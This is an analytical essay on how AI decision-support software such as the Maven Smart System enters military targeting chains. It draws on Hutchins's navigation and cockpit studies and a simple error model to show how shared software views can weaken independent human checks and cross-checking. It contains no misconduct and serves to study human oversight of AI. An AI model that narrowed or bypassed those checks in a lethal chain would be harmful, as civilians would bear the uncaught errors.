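# Where Human Judgment Sits When AI Enters the Middle of a Targeting or Approval Chain

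## How a target is chosen and where AI enters

A targeting chain is the steps by which an armed force finds a possible target, decides whether and how to strike it, and assesses the result. In a large modern force, intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and planners carry out different steps, often in different buildings, before the case reaches the approver, who has formal authority to order or refuse the strike. Since the late 2010s, the United States and several other countries have given some of the middle steps to artificial intelligence. Software now picks objects out of imagery, combines reports and proposes weapons, while people still work before and after it. AI in this position, called mid-chain AI, leaves the approver in place but changes what reaches the approver, and therefore who can catch an error along the way.

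The United States publishes the outline of its targeting process. The main document, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), sets out the doctrine for targeting in operations that involve more than one military service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction since replaced by a newer one, gives more detailed rules for building the file on a single target. Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (2016), written when the instruction became public, highlights its warning that careless work at this stage can damage the country's strategy as well as kill civilians.

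### The six phases

| Phase | Who does the work | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The joint force commander, who leads all the services in one operation | Priorities, criteria for identifying targets, limits on what subordinates may do |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts and targeting specialists; intelligence agencies, where the commander asks for vetting; operations staff and lawyers | A folder on each target and a ranked draft list |
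| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists and certified estimators of civilian harm | Weapon options for each target, with expected damage and expected harm |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | Planners propose; the commander approves, amends or rejects | An approved list and orders to units |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | The units that fly, sail or fire | The strike, and reports from the crew and sensors |
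| 6. Combat assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Findings on damage, and advice on whether to strike again |

The phases are less strictly ordered than they appear in a table. Staff may work on several at once, and intelligence agencies should be able to raise their concerns again in phase 4 if much time has gone by since a target passed its checks.

Most of the work of telling a real target from a mistaken one happens in Phase 2. Analysts first identify the systems that keep an adversary's forces going, such as its fuel supply. They break each system down into parts, such as wells, refineries, pipelines and depots, and look for those whose loss would do the most harm and that the adversary could not quickly replace. Any regional command, military service or supporting agency can then nominate an individual place, person or piece of equipment as a possible target. Analysts compile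 an electronic folder with images, coordinates, sources and a description of the possible target's function. The folder must pass a separate quality-control review for completeness before the possible target counts as a candidate target.

### Vetting and validating a warehouse

In a hypothetical case, an analyst sees army trucks outside a warehouse on the edge of a port town in satellite images and nominates the warehouse as a target, listing it as an ammunition store.

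Vetting checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. For the warehouse, this means checking whether the building is at the location listed in the folder and whether it holds ammunition. Under the 2016 instruction, the joint force sends the folder to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyzes imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications), and may invite other agencies. The reviewers assess nine elements, including the target's identity, location, function, significance and sourcing, and each agency casts one of four votes: concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. The imagery agency might concur on the warehouse because the trucks are clearly visible, while the National Security Agency votes nonconcur because intercepted calls suggest that a grain merchant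 took over the lease in the spring. An agency with no information of its own on the building abstains and must state the reason. If an agency never replies, the joint force may not record that as an abstention and must tell the officer who will decide on validation that the agency did not vote. Reviewers have ten working days for a routine batch of about twenty candidates and 48 hours for an expedited request.

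The agencies vote only on accuracy. Validation checks that a strike would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims and rules. Even if the grain merchant turns out to be a false lead and the warehouse really is full of shells, the warehouse can still fail validation. The shells might supply a garrison that the campaign plan leaves alone, or the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how a force may fire, might exclude the port. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the joint force commander or a senior officer acting for the commander decides. If they approve, the warehouse goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list with conditions such as a ban on cluster munitions, and formally becomes a target. A further validation follows before a strike, because a target that is valid for planning may not yet be valid for engagement.

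Staff keep a no-strike list alongside the target lists. It covers hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other places that international law or the rules of engagement protect. Staff update it continuously, and a place can lose its protection if the adversary uses it for military purposes.

Validation is compulsory, but vetting is not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine calls vetting "an optional process" that the commander starts, meant for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or with both civilian and military uses. It argues against vetting every target because the agencies have limited capacity and a flood of requests would take attention away from the risky cases. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. The 2016 instruction also allows commanders to skip vetting, but advises against it and warns that doing so may significantly increase operational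 risk.

A legal adviser cannot easily catch an error in the target folder, because validation starts from the folder's description. If the folder wrongly calls a grain store an ammunition store, even a careful adviser will apply the law correctly to a false fact and conclude that the target is lawful. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* makes this point about the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. It also sets out the legal duty behind all these checks, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian.

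### From a valid target to a strike

Once the lists exist, the commanders of the air, land and sea forces choose the targets they want to hit in a given period, and staff merge their choices into one ranked list. Weapons specialists work out how the warehouse is vulnerable, which munition would produce the damage the commander wants, and how many are needed. Their models use the building's size and hardness and the weapon's altitude, range and angle of fall. Certified staff estimate the civilian harm from each option. When the expected harm exceeds criteria fixed for the region, the decision moves up to the secretary of defense or the president. Otherwise, the commander uses the estimate to help judge proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the decision to strike will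 not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process."

A military lawyer advises at each level of command. In phase 4 the commander approves, amends or rejects the draft list, which only summarizes each entry because the full folders are too long for a briefing. Units receive their orders, plan the mission, and confirm during execution that the warehouse still matters to the objective and that they have its location right. After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the building and to the supply system it belonged to, check how the munitions performed, look for harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

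Staff can spend weeks preparing the target folder for a warehouse because it doesn't move. This deliberate work produces planned targets. Some are scheduled for a set time, while others have a plan ready but no set time. Targets of opportunity appear, or become reachable, during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. Some were already on a list but had not been selected, and others are unexpected, such as a rocket launcher driving out of a barn. For targets of opportunity, staff follow a faster sequence: find the object, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and decide, engage, and assess. In the fourth step, they must validate the target, check legal restrictions, estimate civilian harm and get approval.

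The same general standards apply to both kinds of target, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that analysts may not describe a fleeting target in the same detail before the strike. Even an expedited vote of the agencies takes 48 hours, twice the usual window, although a commander can ask for a faster one. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs expect a "much abbreviated" round of coordination and approval.

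### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI-enabled decision-support systems by six functions. They take in varied data, generate information suited to each user's role, let users build their own displays, automate steps in carrying out a decision, give users a shared store of knowledge, and feed existing systems directly so that nobody has to retype anything. Besides the American systems, the study cites Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments.

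An autonomous weapon differs at the last step because, once people have activated it, it selects and engages targets without a further human decision. The idea predates the current wave of AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched them to that mode.

The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support software matters in policy. The AI company Anthropic, whose language model Claude ran inside an American targeting system, refused in 2026 to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. But the distinction depends on who triggers the strike, so it is a poor guide to how much of the selection the machine did. An air defense battery in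 automatic mode deals only with fast objects flying toward something it protects. Software that still counts as decision support may have sorted through a whole region's buildings and vehicles before a person decides anything.

### What the Maven operator sees and clicks

The Maven Smart System is the leading American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main software contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public description of the system, pieced together from official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and press reporting.

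The software merges drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals and written reports into a map for the operator. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and put a yellow box around each object they classify as a potential target. In the Pentagon's published demonstrations, the operator selects one of these detections. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and shows time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator compares the options, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

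In the demonstration CSIS describes, detection, labeling, merging and ranking run automatically, and a person clicks to select a target, choose a weapon and give the order. Operators can also confirm or correct the machine's labels. CSIS calls this "human validation," which is easily confused with validation in the doctrinal sense. Confirming that a box marked "truck" contains a truck is much less than that, and it is only a small part of vetting. For the invented warehouse, it would confirm that army trucks are parked outside but not show what is in the building. CSIS's account includes no separate screen for vetting, legal review or the estimate of civilian harm, though staff may well do that work elsewhere in the software or outside it.

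The software enters at several points in phases 2 to 5 of the doctrine. General John Cogbill of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, the unit that pioneered Maven, described the steps in the early exercises to a conference: take in data, use AI to identify potential targets, and "digitally pass those targets to a shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024). Here the software detects potential targets, as the analyst did in the warehouse example, and nominating one means choosing among boxes already on the screen. Software can then rank the targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list, among other uses, a display that gives an artillery officer the likely threats, a priority for engaging each, and the units best placed to do so. Later in the process, software can write and send the formatted orders.

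AI also changes how staff gather material for a target folder, and this may be where it saves the most time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such tools, staff spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. The same month, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

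Large language models, which produce text after training on vast amounts of it, are a more recent addition. According to CSIS, they let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, suggest courses of action and work with uploaded documents. It would be a small step for a tool that works with uploaded documents to draft parts of a target folder, though CSIS reports no such use. If that happens, the lawyer or commander would read a description of the warehouse written by a machine that had summarized human reports and other machines' detections.

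### Twenty people and two thousand

Maven spread quickly. Its first test with the XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, went badly, but two years later it was central to the corps' targeting. By 2025 it had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licenses. CSIS puts the number of users at roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. It also credits Maven with a part in the more than 1,000 strikes of the first day of the 2026 war in Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

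Much of the enthusiasm for AI in targeting comes from one comparison. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. Later accounts disagree on when the corps did this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022, while CSIS dates it to an exercise series in 2023 and 2024.

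The figure shows an impressive saving in labor at a comparable level of performance, but it does not measure accuracy. The published comparison gives no error rate for either cell, so readers can't tell whether the smaller one picked more wrong targets. One cell was also fighting a war, while the other was in an exercise two decades later, with more advanced sensors and communications. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor or judgment. That may be true, but the evidence it offers is about speed and staffing. The ambition has since moved past matching 2003. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour* describes the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Not all of those would be strikes. Divided evenly among 20 people, they would allow 72 seconds per decision.

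It is harder to know what the other 1,980 people were doing. If Cukor's percentages are anywhere near right, most of them were moving data around, and a force loses little judgment by automating that. But some of them, while moving data, will have looked at an image and thought it didn't look like an ammunition store. A headcount doesn't show how much of their work was clerical and how much involved this kind of judgment.

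Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Published doctrine also leaves the final decision to humans, and a person presses the order button on the Maven screen. By then, the warehouse has already been labeled, ranked and matched to a weapon, and thousands of other buildings are no longer in view. A person gives the final order, but where in the chain does the judgment happen?

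## Judgment as work shared among people and instruments

Distributed cognition is the theory that a group and its instruments can together do thinking that no member does alone. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who worked as a civilian scientist at a US Navy laboratory in San Diego, based it largely on what he saw on the bridges of Navy ships in the 1980s. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats a navigation team and its charts, sights and logbook as one thinking system. He asks what information the system holds, in what form, and how one form turns into the next, as a psychologist would ask about one mind. If thinking can be spread across a group in this way, the judgment in a targeting chain may not sit with any one person, even the person who gives the order.

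### Three lines on a chart

The book centers on a ship that carried helicopters for amphibious landings. Hutchins calls it the *Palau* to protect its crew. In open water, one sailor could navigate alone. Close to land, the calculations had to be done too quickly for one person, so a team of up to ten took over and fixed the ship's position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of scholars' reviews of the book, describes this cycle role by role.

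Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship. At a signal over the intercom, they sight three landmarks and read off each one's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from true north. They call the numbers in to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each number on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. Another sailor measures the water's depth, and from time to time the team compares the result with radar, satellite readings and dead reckoning, an estimate from the ship's speed and heading. The navigator and an assistant supervise, but nobody on the team follows everything at once.

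If a lighthouse bears 040° from the ship, the ship must lie on a line running from the lighthouse toward 220°, the opposite direction. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship lies where the two cross. Two lines are enough for a position, but the team always draws a third. Any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, so with only two, a misread bearing would put the ship in the wrong place and nothing on the chart would show the error. Three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, and an error in one bearing makes the triangle larger. The faulty line shifts by roughly the distance to the landmark multiplied by the error in radians, so a three-degree error on a tower two nautical miles away moves the line by nearly 200 meters.

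A large triangle doesn't show which of the three bearings is wrong. The plotter has to work that out from the depth, the last few positions or a fresh sighting.

Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report "surprisingly high rates of error" among the teams they watched on several ships. The teams caught nearly all of these errors themselves, so someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected them. The paper gives no counts, and all the teams were doing satisfactory work, so it is better evidence of how good teams recover than of how often teams fail.

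By this account, someone can catch an error only if they can see it, know enough to expect something different, and are paying attention. It also helps if people look at the same number in different ways. A bearing taker may see 137 as just three digits on a scale, but the plotter has to turn it back into a direction across a harbor, where an impossible direction stands out. Seifert and Hutchins describe bearing takers who act as "meter readers" and pass on numbers they could have recognized as absurd, even though they are looking at the landmark themselves. One remedy would be a compass display that shows the full circle instead of a small part of it, so that the taker sees which direction a number represents. The drawback is that a taker who expects a certain number may read that number off the scale even when it is wrong.

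Sailors usually start by taking bearings and work their way up to plotting, so whoever receives a number has probably had the job of producing it, which helps them see how a mistake came about. In one of the paper's examples, a ship was already west of the harbor entrance at noon, and a novice had to say how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice marked a point four hours' sailing from the entrance. A more experienced sailor saw that the trip home from there would take the whole four hours. The right method was to start with the four hours, subtract the time needed to get home from the ship's present position, and sail west for half of what remained. An expert can recognize the easier problem that the novice solved by mistake, and explain the difference.

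AI in the middle of the chain weakens this kind of diagnosis. An officer who receives a detection from software may have spent years reading imagery, but has never classified an image the way the model does, and so will find it harder to guess what mistake produced a strange label.

Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculation and only monitors the work and how well it matches the world outside. This leaves one fewer person to do the calculation, and the evaluator may notice an error later than someone doing the calculation would. Under the stress of a heavy workload, people make more mistakes and have less attention for other people's.

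### The gyrocompass failure

A gyrocompass gives directions from true north, so the plotter can normally use bearings as they come in. When the *Palau*'s gyrocompass failed, the bearing takers could measure only relative bearings, the angles between the ship's bow and each landmark. To convert them, the team needed the ship's heading from a magnetic compass, with two corrections. Variation, as the Naval History and Heritage Command explains, arises because the magnetic and geographic poles don't coincide, and it changes with place and year. Deviation comes from the ship's own magnetism and depends on its heading. The full calculation is:

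- compass heading + deviation = magnetic heading
- magnetic heading + variation = true heading
- true heading + relative bearing = true bearing

Easterly corrections are positive and westerly ones negative. Suppose the compass reads 040°, deviation is 3° east and variation is 14° east. The true heading is 057°, and a tower 110° clockwise from the bow has a true bearing of 167°. Repeating the full calculation for each of three landmarks takes nine additions per fix. A team that works out the true heading once and reuses it needs five.

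*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how a team with no plan for dividing this arithmetic searched chaotically, trying different arrangements until it settled into a stable one. Some of the changes came from conscious thought, but in Hutchins's analysis the division of labor did not. Each person adjusted to what seemed to be needed at the moment, and the members could have described the new arrangement only once it existed. Hutchins writes that the solution "was clearly discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it.

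"Clearly" is a strong word for a conclusion about what people had not yet understood, drawn from one incident on one ship. But it is easy to believe the more modest point that people can reorganize their work without anyone deciding how. When a targeting staff receives new software, each member may adjust in sensible ways, such as no longer looking at images the software has already labeled, and the staff may end up with a division of work that nobody chose and no manual describes.

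### Speeds on a card, a dial and a screen

Hutchins analyzed a smaller system, the airliner cockpit, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). A jet's wing is shaped for fast flight, so to fly slowly before landing, the crew extends slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the aircraft comes too close to a stall, in which the wing no longer produces enough lift. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew needs a new set for each landing.

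On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the crew prepares these speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing. The pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight off the fuel panel, say 121,600 pounds, and turns to the 122,000-pound card in a printed booklet. The card lists 227 knots as the minimum speed with flaps and slats retracted, and 128 knots for landing with full flaps. This pilot props the card up where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the other pilot reads them back. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of their own airspeed dial.

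As the aircraft slows, the needle moves toward the first marker, and the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting. The other pilot checks that the speed is suitable and moves the handle. Before landing, each pilot compares the markers with those on the other dial and with the card. At 500 feet, the pilot not flying calls out something like "five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", which means the aircraft is 500 feet up, four knots fast, and descending at 700 feet per minute.

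Once the markers are in place, neither pilot has to remember or even read the number 227. They only have to see whether the needle is getting close. Hutchins writes that "the memory of the cockpit is not made primarily of pilot memory." Pilots also found a use that the engineers had not planned for the orange marker showing the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target.

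The checks catch different mistakes. Comparing the markers with the card would expose transposed digits, probably the most frequent error in copying the speeds. It would not expose a wrong card, because both pilots would have set their markers to the same wrong numbers. To catch a wrong card, someone has to compare the weight printed on it with the weight on the fuel panel, a few inches above the card. Hutchins drew on an airline's manual and more than 100 flights in the cockpit, during which he never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. His account is deliberately simplified. It explains how the checks could catch an error but doesn't measure how often they do.

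Screens were already taking over parts of this work. Crews with a flight management computer could look up the speeds on one of its pages. A pilot writing in AOPA's *Proficient Pilot* recalls having much less to memorize for the Boeing 767 in 1984 than for earlier jets, because the panels displayed much of that information. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called for a speed marker that would set itself whenever the flaps moved.

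A marker like that would end copying errors, but it would also remove most of the occasions on which the pilots deal with the number. Nobody would need to say it aloud or read it back, and no card on the panel would show the weight under the speeds. If the computer had the wrong weight, both dials would agree, and neither pilot would have done anything that might have raised a doubt. Designers could restore some of these checks, for example by displaying the weight next to the speeds and requiring a pilot to confirm it from another source, but they would first have to notice that the old routine had given pilots chances to catch a wrong weight.

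The same trouble occurred at sea in 1995, when the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its satellite receiver lost its signal and the officers kept trusting the displayed position. *On Your Watch*, a study of the accident, argues that automation changes the task it is meant to support, creates new ways to make errors, and delays the chance to notice them.

### Computation, authority and discretion

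Hutchins uses "computation" broadly, to mean every step that carries information from one medium to another, from the sight to the intercom to the log to the chart. Most of a position fix is computation in this sense and requires care more than judgment. Judgment is needed when the procedure and the evidence leave something open, as when the plotted lines form a large triangle and the plotter must decide which line to distrust.

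Authority is the formal right to have one's decision count. The officer who directs the ship's movements has authority over its course, but may know less than the plotter about whether the last fix was reliable. Discretion is the room that the rules leave for choice. An approver who may refuse any strike has a lot of discretion, but could use it without judgment, for example by tossing a coin. A bearing taker has almost no discretion, but can still judge well by noticing that a reading makes no sense.

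More discretion therefore does not guarantee more judgment. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a double bind for people who work with procedures. They may stick to a procedure when the situation calls for a change, or change it and get the change wrong. They need a way to tell when to change the procedure, and a rule that only permits departures doesn't give them one.

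A working test places judgment at a step in the chain to the extent that the person there has their own evidence, has real alternatives, and would change the outcome by seeing the case differently. The test can help people ask questions about a chain, but no one has validated it as a measure.

The plotter does well on all three counts, despite following a strict routine and having no authority over the ship's course. The evidence is the three bearings, the earlier positions and the depth. The plotter also has alternatives and can, for example, discard a line, ask for another sighting or choose a different landmark. The officer steers by what the plotter draws.

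An image analyst may exercise judgment on some questions in a case and not on others. In the hypothetical warehouse case from the first section, software has drawn a box around a shape in a satellite image and labeled it a truck. An analyst who can enlarge the image, call up other passes and correct the label has evidence and alternatives, and the correction changes what happens if it carries through to the next step. That analyst then exercises judgment about whether the shape is a truck, but little about whether the building holds ammunition, unless the analyst also sees the intercepted calls about the grain merchant. An analyst who looks only at boxes exercises no judgment about vehicles the software failed to mark. If the corrections go into a log for retraining the model next month while the nomination goes forward unchanged, the analyst has evidence but no influence on this case.

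Suppose an approver sees only the line "ammunition store, validated, low expected civilian harm." The approver has the authority to refuse, and a refusal would change the outcome. The approver may also have good evidence about other matters, such as what the campaign needs this week or how an ally would react, and can judge whether the strike is worthwhile. But the line is the approver's only evidence that the building is an ammunition store, and without a reason to doubt it, the approver has no grounds to refuse on that question. An approver who can open the folder, or call the analyst and ask what the agencies disagreed about, is in a much better position, provided there is time.

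The test undervalues overlapping checks. Suppose the recorder notices an absurd bearing and has it retaken, but the plotter would have caught it a minute later. The recorder's alertness didn't change where the ship went, so the third condition gives it little weight. Yet the recorder did exercise judgment, and a crew of such people is safer than one without them. Looking at one person at a time misses this, which is a reason to consider the chain as a whole.

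### Can a whole chain judge?

The argument that judgment can belong to a whole chain runs as follows:

1. To judge a case is to do certain work: gather evidence, interpret it, check it against expectations, and reach a conclusion that guides action.
2. Such work counts as thinking because of how it handles information, wherever it takes place.
3. In some organizations, no single member does all of this work on a case, or follows all of it.
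4. The quality of the conclusion depends on how the parts fit together, so it can't be predicted from the abilities of the members taken one by one.
5. In such organizations, then, the judgment belongs to the people and instruments together.

The factual premises, 3 and 4, have good support from the *Palau*. Individuals on its teams made many errors, but the teams still produced reliable positions because of the third line, the spoken repetition and the sailors' careers. The arrangement can also do harm. In Hutchins's computer simulation of communicating groups, more communication was not always better.

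Premise 2 is more contested. Nardi, an anthropologist who studies how people use computers, objects that the theory lacks a settled unit of analysis because its users choose a new one "on the fly" for every case they study. If the analyst can draw the boundary anywhere, the claim that the chain judged may depend more on the analyst's choice than on the chain itself. Hutchins accepts that the boundary moves and defends this by arguing that one person's skin is the right boundary for some questions, but for others it cuts through the connections that need explaining. That seems a fair answer for the plotter's triangle, where one can trace each connection and see what would happen without it, but it is less convincing for a large staff whose connections nobody has mapped.

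The main objection is to Premise 1. Finding a ship's position and deciding whether to kill people are different kinds of work. The ship has a true position, which the team will eventually learn. No measurement settles whether the military value of a warehouse justifies the expected deaths of three people who live beside it. Someone has to weigh the two, which requires understanding what both mean, and be ready to give reasons afterward. Charts and ranking software can do neither. A staff can discuss the reasons, but people still have to judge whether they are good or bad. Moral responsibility raises further questions, but the objection already applies to the weighing.

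Hutchins allows for this, writing that the larger system contains persons "who cannot be described entirely in computational terms." The sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, went further and wanted to give up the picture of an individual mind "endowed with consciousness and responsibility," which he regarded as a modern myth. An armed force can't easily give it up, because the law places duties on those who plan and decide on attacks, and those duties must apply to people.

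A reply comes from work on joint cognitive systems. The engineering psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods use this term for people and machines that together keep a situation under control. They define such a system by what it does and pay less attention to what goes on inside each part. On this view, only a person weighs reasons, but the weighing is one step in a larger activity, and the other steps supply the reasons. Studying the approver's mind alone would explain little about why the approver said yes to a grain store.

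Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, give an early example of the problem with explanations that stop at one person. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook because their observations did not match. The astronomer Bessel later studied the case and found systematic factors that made such observations imprecise, which firing Kinnebrook had not addressed. Critics of the joint-systems approach want to take it further. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, whose title plays on Hutchins's, calls the approach an advance on studying individual pilots but argues that neither his account nor a later one adequately describes the cockpit.

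The reply is persuasive about causes, but it doesn't answer the objection about weighing. A team can keep a situation under control without ever asking whether it should be in it, and a chain could be excellent at finding ammunition stores while nobody in it thought about the people next door. The most defensible view is that a whole chain can judge whether the building is an ammunition store, much as the *Palau*'s team judged the ship's position, but that a person, relying on the chain for the facts, has to judge whether to strike it given who lives nearby.

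Even on matters of fact, people in a chain need to understand how others will use the information they pass on. Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts, who studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, used the term "collective mind" for groups that work reliably under constant pressure. Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations* summarizes their account as saying that members of such a group act with an understanding of how their actions connect to everyone else's. A recorder who repeats a bearing aloud knows that the plotter is about to draw a line with it, and may hesitate over a number that would put the ship ashore. Software that labels a truck and passes the label on has no such check unless a designer builds one in, such as a flag for unusual cases. Without one, the people on either side of it have to do the checking, and they can do so only if they know what the software leaves out.

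## Independent checks and shared errors

Several people may review a target file and catch no more errors than one person would. Extra reviewers help more when their checks are independent, meaning that their mistakes have different causes. A common cause is a single fault, such as a stale record, that makes several checks fail together.

In the warehouse example, a weapons specialist, a lawyer and an approver all handle the file after the analyst. If all three rely on the analyst's description, "ammunition store," they add three signatures without checking whether it is correct.

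### What three checks are worth

A short calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let N be the number of nominations and e the share of them that are wrong. Each file goes through k checks, and each check on its own would miss a share m of the errors. If the checks are independent, an error survives only when every one of them happens to miss it, so the chances multiply:

errors that survive = N × e × m^k

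Now let c be the fraction of misses that have a common cause. In those cases the checks succeed or fail together, so k checks are worth only one:

errors that survive = N × e × [c × m + (1 − c) × m^k]

With 1,000 nominations, of which 4 percent are wrong, 40 errors enter the chain. If each check misses 30 percent of them, this many get through:

| Fraction of misses with a common cause (c) | Survivors after three checks | Survivors after four checks |
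|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real force, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. At c = 0.5, a fourth reviewer removes less than half an error, and even a hundred reviewers would leave six errors, because N × e × c × m doesn't shrink as k grows. Keeping three reviewers and lowering c to 0.25 leaves fewer errors than that. Engineers who study backup equipment use a similar formula, the beta-factor model, because two pumps with the same design fault are not much safer than one.

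The formula treats all errors as equally hard to spot, but a well-made decoy may fool every reviewer even if they work separately. It also doesn't count the correct nominations that a check wrongly rejects.

### How AI raises or lowers c

AI in the middle of a chain can make every reviewer more accurate and still let more errors through. Suppose that without AI, each of three reviewers misses 30 percent of errors and c is 0.1, so about 2.2 of the 40 errors survive. If software lowers each reviewer's miss rate to 20 percent but raises c to 0.6 because all three now depend on it, about 4.9 survive. Testing the reviewers one at a time would show their lower miss rates but not the increase in surviving errors.

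The fraction rises when later reviewers see only the software's picture. CSIS notes that with the separate systems Maven replaced, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. This wasted a great deal of time, and nobody designed it as a safeguard, but an error in one database was less likely to appear in all of them.

Merging the sources should also help analysts catch errors that show up as a conflict between sources. An analyst who sees the army trucks and the grain merchant's phone calls on one map may notice a conflict that two analysts in separate buildings would have missed. Merging doesn't help with errors that arise in the merging itself, such as a report attached to the wrong building, or with vehicles that the model never marked. A reviewer can catch those only by going back to the original image or report, which takes time. According to GZERO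 Media (2026), which draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting, Maven's capacity was about 1,000 targets a day before language models and is 5,000 with them, and Manson believes the ability to cross-check is eroding. Five times as many nominations would mean five times as many surviving errors even if m and c stayed the same.

The same technology can lower c when it brings in other evidence. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary military assessment, which concluded that the intelligence maps behind the Minab strike failed to show that a former part of a military base had become a school. Software could compare the coordinates in every target file with public maps, lists of schools and recent commercial imagery, and send any mismatch to the people who vet the target. People can make these comparisons too, but not for thousands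 of files a week.

Such a check can be useful even if it misses many errors. In the case where three reviewers share half their misses, 6.5 errors survive. If the map comparison misses half of all errors, for reasons unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, it reduces that number to 3.3. A fourth person who reads the same folder and misses just 30 percent of errors reduces it only to 6.2.

The benefit depends on the evidence being separate. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. If those outlines come from the same no-strike list that the staff consult, a school missing from the list will also be missing from the map, and a reviewer who checks both may think two sources agree. Having another language model reread the folder has the same weakness. Public maps also have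 gaps, especially in poor or closed countries, and an adversary could edit them. Staff would also learn to dismiss the warnings if too many were false alarms.

### Agreeing too early

Reviewers who start with separate evidence can lose their independence by talking to each other. Hutchins explored this in *Cognition in the Wild* with a computer simulation in which each person is a small network of possible beliefs about a situation. Compatible beliefs strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other until the network settles on one of two consistent interpretations. The evidence and the network's initial leaning influence which one it reaches. It then tends to keep that interpretation when contrary evidence arrives, much as people explain away what doesn't fit.

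Hutchins then linked several networks, so that a strong belief in one pushed the others toward the same belief. He varied which networks communicated, how strongly they influenced each other, and when communication began. Without links, networks with different leanings and evidence could reach different readings. With strong links from the start, they moved together to one reading and kept it even if the evidence favored the other, so a group's reading could be harder to change than its members' readings would have been alone. When the networks formed their own readings before communicating, more of their differences survived, and the group still had alternatives to compare.

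The simulation demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how often it occurs in real staffs. It does support the vetting procedure as written, in which each agency votes based on its own sources. A live map reduces that independence. Palantir's documentation, quoted by CSIS, describes interfaces that "share a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace." If the software's label appears on everyone's screen at once, everyone starts from the same interpretation.

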